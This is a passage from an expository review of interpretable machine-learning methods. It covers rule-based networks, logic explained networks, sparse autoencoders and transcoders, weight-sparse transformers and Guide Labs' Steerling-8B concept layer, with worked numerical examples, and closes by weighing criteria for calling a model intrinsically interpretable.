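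The difference between 0.8 and 1 is harmless, but it can grow. If the unit had ten conditions, each with a weight of 0.2, and all of them failed, the soft value would be 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, while the readable rule would still be true. A model that predicts with soft values but displays hard rules can therefore show a rule that contradicts its calculation.

Wang and colleagues avoid this by making predictions with the hard version. The soft version is only there to guide training:

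$$\Delta w=-\eta\times\frac{\partial\,\text{error}}{\partial\, y_{\text{hard}}}\times\frac{\partial\, y_{\text{soft}}}{\partial w}$$

Here Δ*w* is the change to a weight *w*, and η sets the step size. The first fraction is the rate at which the error changes with the hard model's output, and the second is the rate at which the soft model's output changes with the weight. The update thus combines the hard model's error with the soft model's gradient.

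Two further changes make this work for large datasets. A product of many numbers below 1 is so close to zero that training stalls, so the program replaces each product *v* with 1/(1 − log *v*), which turns 10⁻¹⁰ into about 0.04. For inputs such as age or income, the program also generates random cut-off points, and the network learns which to use.

*Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification* (2023), an extended version of the work, found that the soft and hard outputs differ more with every layer, because each soft layer receives the previous layer's inexact output. Models with four layers of rules did not train well. The paper's solution was to pass each layer's hard output to the next, so the differences no longer accumulate.

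The table gives the F1 score in percent for eight of the 14 datasets in the extended version. XGBoost combines up to several hundred decision trees.

| Data | Rule layers | Single decision tree | Ordinary network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 84.7 | 81.0 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| Income of adults | 80.4 | 77.1 | 79.6 | 80.6 |
| Bank marketing | 77.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 74.7 |
| Chess endgames | 89.7 | 79.2 | 77.9 | 90.0 |
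| Connect-4 positions | 72.0 | 61.2 | 70.6 | 70.7 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 96.1 | 87.6 | 92.3 | 96.4 |
| Activity from smartphone sensors | 99.0 | 93.4 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| Small pictures of clothes | 89.6 | 79.6 | 89.4 | 89.8 |

The rule layers clearly beat the single tree and were about as accurate as XGBoost. The comparison with Concept Rule Sets, an earlier rule network, shows how much the results depend on the training method. Concept Rule Sets randomly switches weights to hard values during training so that its soft and hard versions behave alike. It did well on small datasets (81.0% on income) but scored only 5.1% on the smartphone data. Wang and colleagues attribute the low score to its soft logic functions and its training method, and note that hard rules from a large network of this kind can behave very differently from the network.

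The rules vary in how readable they are. One model for predicting whether mild memory problems will develop into Alzheimer's disease had six rules, averaging two conditions each, and an F1 score of 0.87. Its first rule requires a high value on a brain scan for amyloid, a protein linked to the disease, and a small entorhinal cortex, a region involved in memory. This rule adds 0.80 to the score for Alzheimer's and subtracts 0.24 from the score against. Another rule, for amyloid together with a raised level of the protein tau, adds 0.21 and subtracts 0.41. A doctor could calculate the scores by hand. If a patient meets only these two rules, the score for Alzheimer's is 1.41 (including a constant of 0.40) and the score against is −0.65, so the model predicts Alzheimer's.

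The strongest rules in the bank model had five or six conditions each, and a model with a weaker penalty on complexity has many more rules with small weights. Wang and colleagues suggest that users look first at the rules with large weights. This is sensible, but the shortened list leaves out part of the calculation. The design is also limited to tables. It treated each clothing image as a row of 784 separate pixels, and a rule about individual pixels explains little.

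Pinto and Paquette (2025), in *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, took a different route to readable weights. Their network looks for students who exploit a mathematics program, for example by requesting hints until it reveals the answer. Each filter represents a pattern of up to three consecutive actions, and the training loss includes the penalty

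$$\sum |w^2-w|$$

which is zero for weights of 0 and 1 and largest, among the values in between, at 0.5. The weights thus end up close to yes or no during training, and there is less to lose when someone reads them as a rule. Training uses some additional layers, but the finished model doesn't. It flags a sequence of actions if any pattern matches.

Pinto and Paquette report that the network learned patterns that indicate this behaviour. For comparison, 13 patterns written with the help of a human expert had reached a kappa of 0.33 on the same data, and an earlier machine-learning model had reached 0.22. Kappa measures agreement with human labels beyond chance, where 1 is perfect. The network has room for 2,048 patterns, so whether people can understand its explanations depends on how many it uses.

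### Formulas read off a soft network

Logic explained networks also produce rules, but they usually predict with soft values. *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) defines them as networks that take human-understandable concepts as inputs and explain their outputs with logical formulas. The concepts may come straight from the data or from a concept bottleneck. A logic explained network can classify inputs itself, or it can learn to mimic a separate black box, in which case its formula describes only the imitation.

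A version in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) works as follows for each class:

1. The importance γⱼ of concept *j* is the sum of the absolute weights that lead from it into the network.
2. A softmax turns these numbers into shares, and the program divides them by the largest, so that the most important concept has a value of 1.
3. The network multiplies each concept by its value before using it. A penalty during training favours solutions in which few concepts matter.
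4. After training, the program rounds the concepts and the predictions to yes or no and lists them in a table. It leaves out concepts whose value is below 0.5.
5. Each row with a "yes" prediction becomes a statement joined by "and", such as "black wings and not small". The program joins the most common statements by "or" for as long as this improves the formula's accuracy on held-out data.

The program can then simplify the result. For instance, "(person and nose) or (not person and nose)" is the same as "nose".

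Barbiero and colleagues call the method explainable by design rather than post-hoc, because the architecture and the penalty push the network toward simple formulas. They report that on four tasks it matched black-box models in accuracy and did better than decision trees and similar models. But the network doesn't use the formula to make its prediction, and information can be lost at two points.

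The first loss comes from the cut-off for importance. If three concepts have γ values of 3, 2 and 0, their values after the second step are 1, 0.37 and 0.05 (with a softmax temperature of 1). The cut-off removes the second concept from the formula, but the network still receives it at 37% of its strength.

Rounding the concepts can also lose information. Barbiero and colleagues point out that the values (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9) both become "no, yes", and suggest splitting such concepts into finer ones. In the leakage example with cats and dogs, the concept values for "fur" and "tail" were 0.9 and 0.7 for every cat and 0.7 and 0.9 for every dog. A soft network can use these values to separate the animals perfectly, but after rounding, the formula for both is "fur and tail".

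Like DeepRED's rules, these formulas therefore describe a network, in this case one trained to be easy to describe. They need the same test, which is to measure their accuracy and fidelity on new data. Ciravegna and colleagues recommend this test and count it as an advantage of logical formulas that anyone can carry it out.

The Deep Concept Reasoner, which Barbiero and other researchers introduced in 2023, uses a rule to compute each prediction. For each input, small networks take concept embeddings, vectors that carry more information than a concept's name, and determine which concepts belong in the rule and whether each should be true or false. The model then evaluates the rule on the concepts' truth values, so the rule produces the answer. But the choice of rule depends on vectors that people can't interpret. A user who sees "yellow and not round, so banana" learns how the model got from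 the rule to the answer, but not why it used this rule for this picture.

### Dividing the inputs between rules and a black box

Tong Wang and Qihang Lin developed hybrid models in which a small set of rules makes the predictions for the inputs it covers and an existing black box makes the rest. A hospital might apply the rule "if the patient is under 40 and has normal blood pressure, the risk is low" and use a neural network for everyone else. The method chooses rules based on the accuracy of the combined model, the simplicity of the rules and the share of inputs they cover.

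How much accuracy this costs depends only on the inputs that the rules take over, because the black box still handles the others as before:

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{hybrid}}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{black box}}-t\,(a_{\text{box}}-a_{\text{rules}})$$

Here *t* is the share of inputs that the rules decide, and *a* is the accuracy of each model on those inputs alone. Suppose a black box is right about 900 of 1,000 patients. A few rules cover 500 straightforward cases, of which the black box gets 480 right and the rules 475. The hybrid is then right about 895 patients, so half of all decisions have a readable reason and accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%. If broader rules cover 800 patients and get 700 right where the black box would get 745, accuracy falls to 85.5%. Handing the first cases to the rules lowers accuracy only slightly because simple rules are good enough for them, and accuracy rises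 if the rules do better than the black box there.

When a rule in a hybrid model decides a case, that rule is the actual reason for the decision, and an outsider can check which cases the rules decided. If the rules decide 80% of patients' cases, the only explanation for the other 20% is that no rule applied. Those cases are also likely to be the more difficult ones, where a doctor would most want to know the reason. Developers should report accuracy separately for the cases decided by the rules and those decided by the network.

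## Feature and concept layers inside language models

A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of many thousands. A hundred named concepts or a short list of rules can't determine that choice. Researchers who want readable components therefore use much larger sets of features, which they usually learn from the model's activations because nobody has labels for them.

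### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which Gong and colleagues used to find concepts in CLIP's activations, are also popular for language models. For the activation vector **x** at one layer, the encoder computes a strength *z*ⱼ for every feature in the dictionary, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction **d**ⱼ by its strength and adds up the results:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{b}+\sum_j z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

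The language model stays frozen while the autoencoder learns. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training loss as

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\lambda\|\mathbf{z}\|_1\big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths, and λ sets how much it counts.

Suppose the activations are (3.1, 3.9), λ is 0.1, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features can reproduce the activations exactly with strengths of 3.1 and 3.9, for a loss of 0.1 · 7 = 0.70. The third feature alone, with a strength of 5, gives (3, 4). Its squared error is 0.02, and its total loss is 0.02 + 0.1 · 5 = 0.52. Training minimizes the loss, so it favors the single feature despite the small error.

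Researchers can read the active features without changing the model's predictions, which gives an ordinary post-hoc explanation. They can also insert the autoencoder into the model, so that its reconstruction replaces the activations. In the example, the later layers then receive (3, 4) instead of (3.1, 3.9). These layers use only what the dictionary can express, but the predictions come from a modified model.

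Splicing a sparse autoencoder into a language model makes the model's predictions worse. The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If this probability falls from 50% to 45%, the loss rises by about 0.11. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) describe the increase from splicing as significant, even for autoencoders trained with the language model's own gradients to limit it. They kept the autoencoder fixed and fine-tuned the language model around it. This reverses the usual order by fitting the model to its explanation, so the features describe the fine-tuned model.

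Adding the error **x** − **x̂** back to the reconstruction avoids the loss. But it restores the original activations whatever the dictionary contains, so the error is a side channel, like the residual in a hybrid concept bottleneck.

### Transcoders and replacement models

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model, but not how a layer produced them. A transcoder takes a layer's input and predicts its output using a few features from a large dictionary, so it can replace the layer. The features of a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to several later layers. Researchers can replace the original layers with transcoders and use the resulting replacement model to trace how features in one layer activate features in the next and finally change the output.

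*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) presents graphs of such connections for models in commercial use. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) describes two limits of this method. It doesn't fully explain why an attention head attends to one position and not another, and the general connections between features are so noisy that researchers have to draw a new graph for every prompt. A circuit is a set of units and connections that together perform a task, and circuits found this way may partly reflect the researchers' choice of features instead of the model's own mechanism. The graph also describes the replacement model rather than the original, just as the attention weights of a retrained copy describe only the copy.

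### How well do random features do?

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some far more frequent than others. They trained four kinds of autoencoder, which all explained about 71% of the variance. The best kind recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost exclusively the most frequent ones.

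Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose training was restricted. In one version, the feature directions were random and fixed. Another could adjust its directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a third, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, so chance largely determined which texts activated a feature.

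The table shows results for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, with one column for each of two types of autoencoder. The editing test transfers feature strengths from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still output that Parisians speak French.

| Autoencoder | Share of variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
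| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Random directions, fixed | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Random encoder, fixed | 0.60 | 0.63 |

In another test, one language model described each feature in words, and a second used the description to predict which texts would activate it. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained autoencoder and 88% for the version kept near its random start. Korznikov and colleagues also tested how well a single feature can detect a concept such as sentiment. At one setting, fixed random directions were as accurate as fully trained ones (0.70). They suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with any given concept by chance.

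The version that came closest to full training is only partly random, though. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one, which leaves a lot of room for learning. The versions with fixed random parts did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, so those two tests detect some learning. Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

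*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) supports that reading. Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests, by running its tests five times on a single autoencoder with different random seeds. On the single-feature detection test, two single-run scores must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. Korznikov and colleagues report a smaller average gap, 0.03, between trained and partly random autoencoders on the same layer of the same model. At some settings, two other tests gave lower scores the longer an autoencoder had trained, and Chanin advises against using them. The most reliable test used 113 datasets instead of five, but even with this test, variants of the same design were hard to tell apart.

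It is also unclear whether the features come from the model or from the text it processes. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that autoencoders often get similar description and reconstruction scores on trained transformers and on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. According to a forum post, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, other researchers replied that the result is valid but partly due to the automatic descriptions. A readable feature may therefore reflect a pattern in the text that remains after random processing, so researchers need to intervene on the feature to show that the model uses it.

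### Codebooks and concept bottlenecks

Codebook features build the dictionary into the model. According to Gao and colleagues' survey of intrinsic designs, Tamkin and colleagues (2024) approximated a layer's activations by a sparse combination of vectors from a learned codebook. The language model and the codebook are trained together on the usual prediction loss and a reconstruction loss. In the simplest form, the layer passes on only the sum of the few codes closest to its activations. For example, if the codes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the layer may use two, activations of (0.9, 0.8) become (1, 1).

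Each code in this kind of codebook is either in use or not, so it can't carry additional information in its exact strength. A feature in a sparse autoencoder can, much as concept probabilities can leak information about the label. But nobody assigns meanings to the codes in advance, so researchers have to work out what each one stands for. The experiments covered only fairly small language models and a limited set of tasks.

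Sun and colleagues' 2025 model, CB-LLM, uses named concepts instead. They used ChatGPT to generate the concepts, with separate lists for tasks such as sorting news into world, sport, business and technology. These concepts don't contain enough information to determine the next word of a text, so CB-LLM adds an unlabelled path alongside the concept bottleneck. To keep concept information out of this path, the researchers use adversarial training. They train one network to predict the concepts from the unlabelled path, and train the path to prevent this.

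This addresses Koh and colleagues' objection that a side channel may carry the named concepts too, but the separation covers only those concepts. The unlabelled path still has to supply most of what the model needs to write a sentence about sport, such as grammar and players' names, and a user can't read any of it.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the weights of the whole network sparse instead of adding a layer. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit has only a few connections, so a person can follow them.

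They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string in a program should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it while every unit outside the circuit stayed at its average activation. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) transformers that predicted code equally well. Disabling only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

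The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text. The sign of that value determines which mark the model writes.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and the model writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should wrongly close a long nested list with one bracket. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the complete model makes this mistake, and found that dense models of similar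 ability make it too. They used the explanation to predict an error they had not yet seen, which is stronger evidence for it than a plausible description of the circuit.

Gao and colleagues hand-picked circuits that looked simple and spent about a day studying each. Their weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and were difficult to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect such models to match the leading systems. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

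To help organisations understand the dense models they already have, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" to an existing dense one. At each layer, one half of the bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half translates them back. During training, they also ran models that combined layers from both, and penalised any difference between these models' predictions and the dense model's.

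The researchers tested the link by changing one readable unit in the sparse model and transferring the change across the bridge to the dense model. When they switched the unit for the type of quotation mark from double to single, the dense model's probability of writing a single quotation mark rose steeply. In a second task, they changed a unit that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the probability of a colon rose, but less. These experiments show that the dense model's activations contain a direction with the expected effect, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit. The researchers call the results preliminary.

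### Steerling-8B: the labels

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, built named concepts into a much larger model from the start of training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B. Steerling is a diffusion model that learns to fill in masked tokens and produces text in blocks of 64 tokens, whereas most language models write one token at a time.

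Guide Labs first needed concept labels for a trillion tokens of text, and none existed. It split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks and had a language model tag each chunk with its subject, purpose, tone and minor details. This gave about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct. A program grouped similar tags, filtered out poor groups and named the rest, which left more than 33,000 concepts. Guide Labs then trained a smaller model to assign these concepts and used it to label all the training text.

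The labels show that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, but not at which token. Training therefore combines the model's estimates *k*ₜ for the masked tokens in a chunk into the probability that at least one of them expresses the concept:

$$k^{\text{chunk}}=1-\prod_t(1-k_t)$$

With estimates of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the result is 1 − 0.5 · 0.8 · 0.9 = 0.64. Training pushes this number towards 1 if the chunk has the label and towards 0 if it doesn't.

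### Steerling-8B: the concept layer

The concept module sits between the transformer and the final layer that computes the logits. It splits the hidden state **h**, the transformer's output for a token, into three parts:

$$\mathbf{h}=\underbrace{\sum_i k_i\mathbf{K}_i}_{\text{labelled concepts}}+\underbrace{\sum_j u_j\mathbf{U}_j}_{\text{unlabelled concepts}}+\underbrace{\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}}_{\text{residual}}$$

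Each concept has a learned direction, **K**ᵢ or **U**ⱼ, and an activation between 0 and 1. The model learns the unlabelled concepts without labels to guide it, and there are about three times as many of them as labelled ones. In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute to each token. The module has 4% of the parameters.

Because the final layer is linear, the logit for a possible output token *y* splits in the same way. With **W**_y for that token's weights, and **k̂** and **û** for the first two sums, it is

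$$\ell_y=\hat{\mathbf{k}}\cdot\mathbf{W}_y+\hat{\mathbf{u}}\cdot\mathbf{W}_y+\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}\cdot\mathbf{W}_y$$

Suppose that, for the token "goal", the labelled concept "football" contributes 1.2, an unlabelled concept contributes 0.5, and the residual contributes 0.8. The logit is 1.2 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.5. Removing "football" in the module lowers the logit to exactly 1.3, because nothing after the module recalculates the other terms.

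This exactness provides little evidence about the concepts themselves, because the module computes the residual by subtracting both groups of concepts from **h**. The three parts therefore add up to **h** even if every label is wrong, and the final layer receives the same vector as it would without the module. An autoencoder with its error added back has the same property.

Steerling's training, by contrast, makes the model depend on the concepts. One loss trains the unlabelled concepts to account for whatever the labelled ones leave out, and another penalizes the two groups for carrying the same information. Training also drops part of the residual at random, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so the model learns to predict without it. To limit leakage, the training procedure often replaces the predicted concepts with the labels early on.

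Guide Labs also tried removing the residual from a smaller model with about 1.5 billion parameters. This forced every prediction to go through concepts, but the prediction loss was considerably higher, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell from about 36% to 31%. The company kept the residual.

### How much runs through the residual

Madsen and colleagues measure the concepts' share of a prediction by comparing the sizes of the three terms, regardless of their signs:

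$$\text{concept contribution}=\frac{|\hat{\mathbf{k}}\cdot\mathbf{W}_y|+|\hat{\mathbf{u}}\cdot\mathbf{W}_y|}{|\hat{\mathbf{k}}\cdot\mathbf{W}_y|+|\hat{\mathbf{u}}\cdot\mathbf{W}_y|+|\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}\cdot\mathbf{W}_y|}$$

In the "goal" example, this is 1.7/2.5 = 68%, leaving 32% for the residual. Steerling's average was 85.1% after the main training run, 87.6% after a further 150 billion tokens of training, and 89.3% after the model had learned to follow instructions. The residual's share therefore fell from about 15% to 12% and then 11%.

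The measure may make these figures look better than they are, for two reasons. First, it counts labelled and unlabelled concepts together. In the example, the concept with a human label accounts for only 1.2/2.5 = 48%, and a user would still have to work out what the unlabelled one means. Second, it ignores cancellation. If the labelled concepts contributed 1.2, the unlabelled ones −1.2 and the residual 0.8, the logit would equal the residual, but the concept contribution would still be 2.4/3.2 = 75%.

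Guide Labs also used a language model to rate how well the tokens favoured by each labelled concept fit the concept's name, and the instruction-following version averaged 3.8 out of 5. That version separated labelled from unlabelled concepts less well than the earlier version, with a dependence score of 2.86 compared with 1.55 (lower is better). Guide Labs designed the model, chose the metrics and made all these measurements. It has released the model, so outside researchers can test it.

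### What the concept layer costs

To find out whether the concept module hurts performance more in larger models, Madsen and colleagues trained many smaller models with and without it, varying the computation a thousandfold. They tested both diffusion models and ordinary models that write one token at a time. With the best model size for each amount of computation, ten times as much computation lowered the loss by about 13% for ordinary models without the module and 15% for those with it. For diffusion models, it lowered the loss by about 11% without the module and 15% with it. The company concludes that the penalty for interpretability is small and does not grow with scale.

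In this comparison, the penalty didn't grow over the range tested. But the smallest models with the module started at a disadvantage. The number of concepts was the same at every model size, so concepts made up about 89% of the parameters in the model with a 10-million-parameter backbone. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is. For Steerling, the curve fitted to small models predicted a loss of 2.61, but the actual loss was 2.72, which means the model typically gives the correct token a probability about 10% lower than predicted.

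The small models' interpretability scores also improved with more computation, though with considerable scatter. A fit based on computation alone predicted a concept contribution of 91.5% for Steerling, higher than the 87.6% that Guide Labs measured at that stage.

The next table gives average benchmark scores in percent. The other models are open, similar in size, and date from 2023 to early 2025. Guide Labs estimates that their developers used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

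| Model | Base version, seven benchmarks | Instruction-following version, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B (diffusion) | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base version scores about 11% below the other models' average of 57.8, close to the 10% that Guide Labs reports. But the instruction-following version, which most people would use, scores about 26% below the average of 45.4 and trails LLaMA3, LLaDA and OLMo 2 by 18 to 22 percentage points.

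These gaps don't measure how much the concept layer lowers performance, because the models also differ in computation and training data. Guide Labs found that its main training run had included too little mathematics and code, and had masked too much of the text towards the end. The further training corrected some of these problems. Comparing the small models with and without the module is fairer, since they were trained on the same data with the same method.

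### Steering with the concepts

If a concept's direction matches its label, adding it to the model's activations should produce text about that concept. Guide Labs tested this with 72 randomly chosen concepts by adding each direction to the hidden states of several layers. A language model then rated the texts from 0 to 2 for the concept's presence and from 0 to 2 for quality.

After the main training run, steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality, while putting the concept's name and description in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. For about a third of the concepts, no amount of steering activated the concept in the module. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model's training, which had not included such changes, so they added short phases in which it learned to respond to them. Steering then scored 1.25 and 1.06, or 1.15 combined, about the same as prompting had scored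 on the earlier version (1.16).

The new phases rewarded the model for activating a concept after its direction was added, and for writing words typical of that concept. The later scores therefore show that Guide Labs can teach a model to write about a subject on command. They are weaker evidence that the concept means the same thing when it activates in ordinary use, which a user reading the contributions to a logit needs to know.

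## Where the line could be drawn

Steerling-8B had a concept layer from the start of training, but part of each prediction bypasses the concepts. Whether it counts as intrinsically interpretable depends on which of several proposed criteria is used. Researchers disagree partly because "intrinsic" describes a model and "post-hoc" describes a procedure, so a post-hoc procedure can be run on an intrinsic model. Margeloiu and colleagues did this when they drew gradient-based heat maps for the units of concept bottlenecks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes a similar distinction, defining interpretability as a property of a model and attribution as the breakdown of a single prediction.

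### Timing

In their 2021 survey, Madsen and colleagues draw the line by timing. They call a method post-hoc if it can be applied to a model that already exists, and intrinsic if it depends on a model that is interpretable by design. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, similarly ask whether interpretability comes before or after the model is fixed.

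This criterion is easy to check, and it matters to courts and bank supervisors, who have to assess existing models. A retroactive method also leaves the model's performance unchanged.

Whether an altered network counts as post-hoc or intrinsically interpretable depends on which model we mean. Yuksekgonul and colleagues added their concept layer after the original model was trained, but the modified model has always included it. The modified model was also less accurate than the original.

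Where the line falls also depends on whether we count from training or from deployment. The 2021 survey does each in a different passage. If a hospital trains a network, converts it into a B-cos network and then deploys it, the conversion is post-hoc if we count from training but not if we count from deployment. Even designs that usually count as built in seldom start from an untrained network. Koh and colleagues' bottlenecks and ProtoPNet both started from backbones pretrained on ImageNet.

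Gambhir and colleagues list sparse autoencoders among the by-design approaches, but also call them especially useful as a post-hoc technique for language models. They argue that interpretability is a deliberate modelling choice rather than an inherent property. This view suits retrofits well, because a developer can make the choice late.

### Reliance

Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, a survey of trends in research on language models, instead draw the line by when the explanation forms relative to the prediction. An intrinsic explanation forms during the prediction and the model relies on it, while a post-hoc explanation comes after the prediction, typically from outside the model. They accept that an intrinsic model can be partly opaque, for example when an ordinary network computes the concepts in a concept bottleneck model.

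Under this criterion, it no longer matters when a developer added the explanatory component. Converted B-cos networks and retrofitted bottlenecks count as intrinsic because they use that component for every prediction. A module that writes a justification for an answer it did not help produce does not count as intrinsic.

But Calderon and Reichart don't apply the definition consistently. They class attention as post-hoc because they group it with other methods that score input words. RETAIN, however, computes its attention weights during the prediction and uses them to produce the output.

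Calderon and Reichart also class as intrinsic all explanations that a model writes about its own predictions. These include "predict-and-explain" designs, where the prediction need not depend on the explanation, and chain-of-thought, where a language model writes out steps towards its answer. The model might reach the answer in a different way, so whether it relies on the written steps has to be tested.

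The definition sets no minimum for reliance. The hybrid version of the retrofitted bottleneck relies on both its named concepts and its unnamed residual.

### Causal necessity

In their survey of intrinsic designs for language models, Gao and colleagues call their criterion causal necessity. A method is intrinsic if its interpretable components lie on the critical computation path, so that "modifying them directly alters the model's output".

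This criterion is useful because anyone with access to the model can test it by changing the component and observing the output. It correctly excludes a network that predicts concepts only as a side task.

The difficulty is that every hidden unit in an ordinary network lies on the path too. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, even edited concepts in networks that have no concept layer. They first train a probe *q* that estimates concepts from the activations **z** of a finished network. When a user wants different concept values **c**′, an algorithm looks for new activations **z**′ that satisfy the probe and stay close to the old ones:

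$$\min_{\mathbf{z}'}\ \lambda\,L_{\text{concept}}\big(q(\mathbf{z}'),\mathbf{c}'\big)+d(\mathbf{z},\mathbf{z}')$$

Here *d* is the distance between the old and new activations, and λ sets how much weight the concepts get. The remaining layers then compute the output from **z**′.

Suppose the activations are (1, 0), the probe computes *z*₁ + *z*₂, and a user wants to set the concept's value to 3. The closest activations that give this value are (2, 1). If the later layers compute 2*z*₁ − *z*₂, this edit raises the output from 2 to 3, even though nobody designed the network to contain the concept.

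Laguna and colleagues also fine-tuned networks to respond better to such edits. They measured the response by how much the prediction error fell after a user supplied concept values. On chest X-rays, the fine-tuned networks responded better than concept bottlenecks did, so response to intervention can't separate a bottleneck from an ordinary network. Gao and colleagues class probes and interventions on a trained model's internal components as post-hoc, so the distinction depends on what "interpretable" means in their criterion, and they don't define it.

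A bottleneck's classifier takes the concept value itself as input, whereas in an ordinary network an algorithm first has to translate the concept into activations. This difference doesn't make the component interpretable. In the earlier example with the arbitrary concepts "furry" and "striped", raising "furry" by 1 lowers the logit by 2/7, so the unit passes the test even though its name is meaningless.

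The word "necessity" is also too strong. An intervention that changes the output shows that a component has some influence, but it doesn't show that the prediction requires that component. A component on the path may also have no effect for a particular input. For example, attention weights have no effect when every position supports the answer equally.

Retrofitted components pass the test. Gao and colleagues accept this for B-cos language models, although they describe intrinsic interpretability as transparency built into the architecture and training, in contrast to tools applied to a trained, fixed model. Their survey classifies sparse autoencoders as post-hoc. That is right for an autoencoder that only describes activations, but once researchers insert it into the model, changing a feature changes the output.

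Gao and colleagues concede that the line between post-hoc and intrinsic interpretability is blurred for models with side channels, but they still class these models as intrinsic designs that give up some fidelity for capability. Under that classification, a model whose concepts contribute 5% of each prediction would count as intrinsic, just like one whose concepts contribute all of it.

### Understanding the whole model

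Lipton's strictest sense of transparency requires that a person can contemplate the entire model at once. This could limit the size of the model or the work needed for one prediction. A balanced decision tree with 1,000 final branches contains 999 tests, but each case passes through only about ten. A doctor could therefore follow the decision for one patient without being able to keep the whole tree in mind.

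This criterion deals with faithfulness directly, because the reader has the model itself and no side channel can remain hidden. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) turned the idea into a test in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*. They represent a model as a graph of calculations. Each part, and each way in which parts combine, needs a claim about what it does and evidence for that claim. A model passes if these explanations cover all the parts and combinations, up to the final output.

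Explaining PREDICT, a statistical model of heart disease risk that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use, took 12 explanations for the individual predictors, four for groups such as demographics, and one for the whole model. A regression with 10,000 inputs probably couldn't be explained this way unless the inputs formed meaningful groups. Each coefficient is easy to explain, but saying that 10,000 of them add up tells the reader almost nothing.

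Merry and colleagues argue that ordinary dense networks also fail their test. A network with four inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output has 336 connections, which can form about 10¹⁰¹ different subsets, and nothing in its structure suggests which subsets have a function. This lack of natural boundaries is a better argument than the number of subsets. A regression with 336 inputs has just as many, but nobody needs to search them because each connection has an obvious role. The lack of boundaries in dense networks also explains why weight-sparse transformers, whose units have few connections, are easier to take apart. Merry and colleagues present their test as sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still be explainable.

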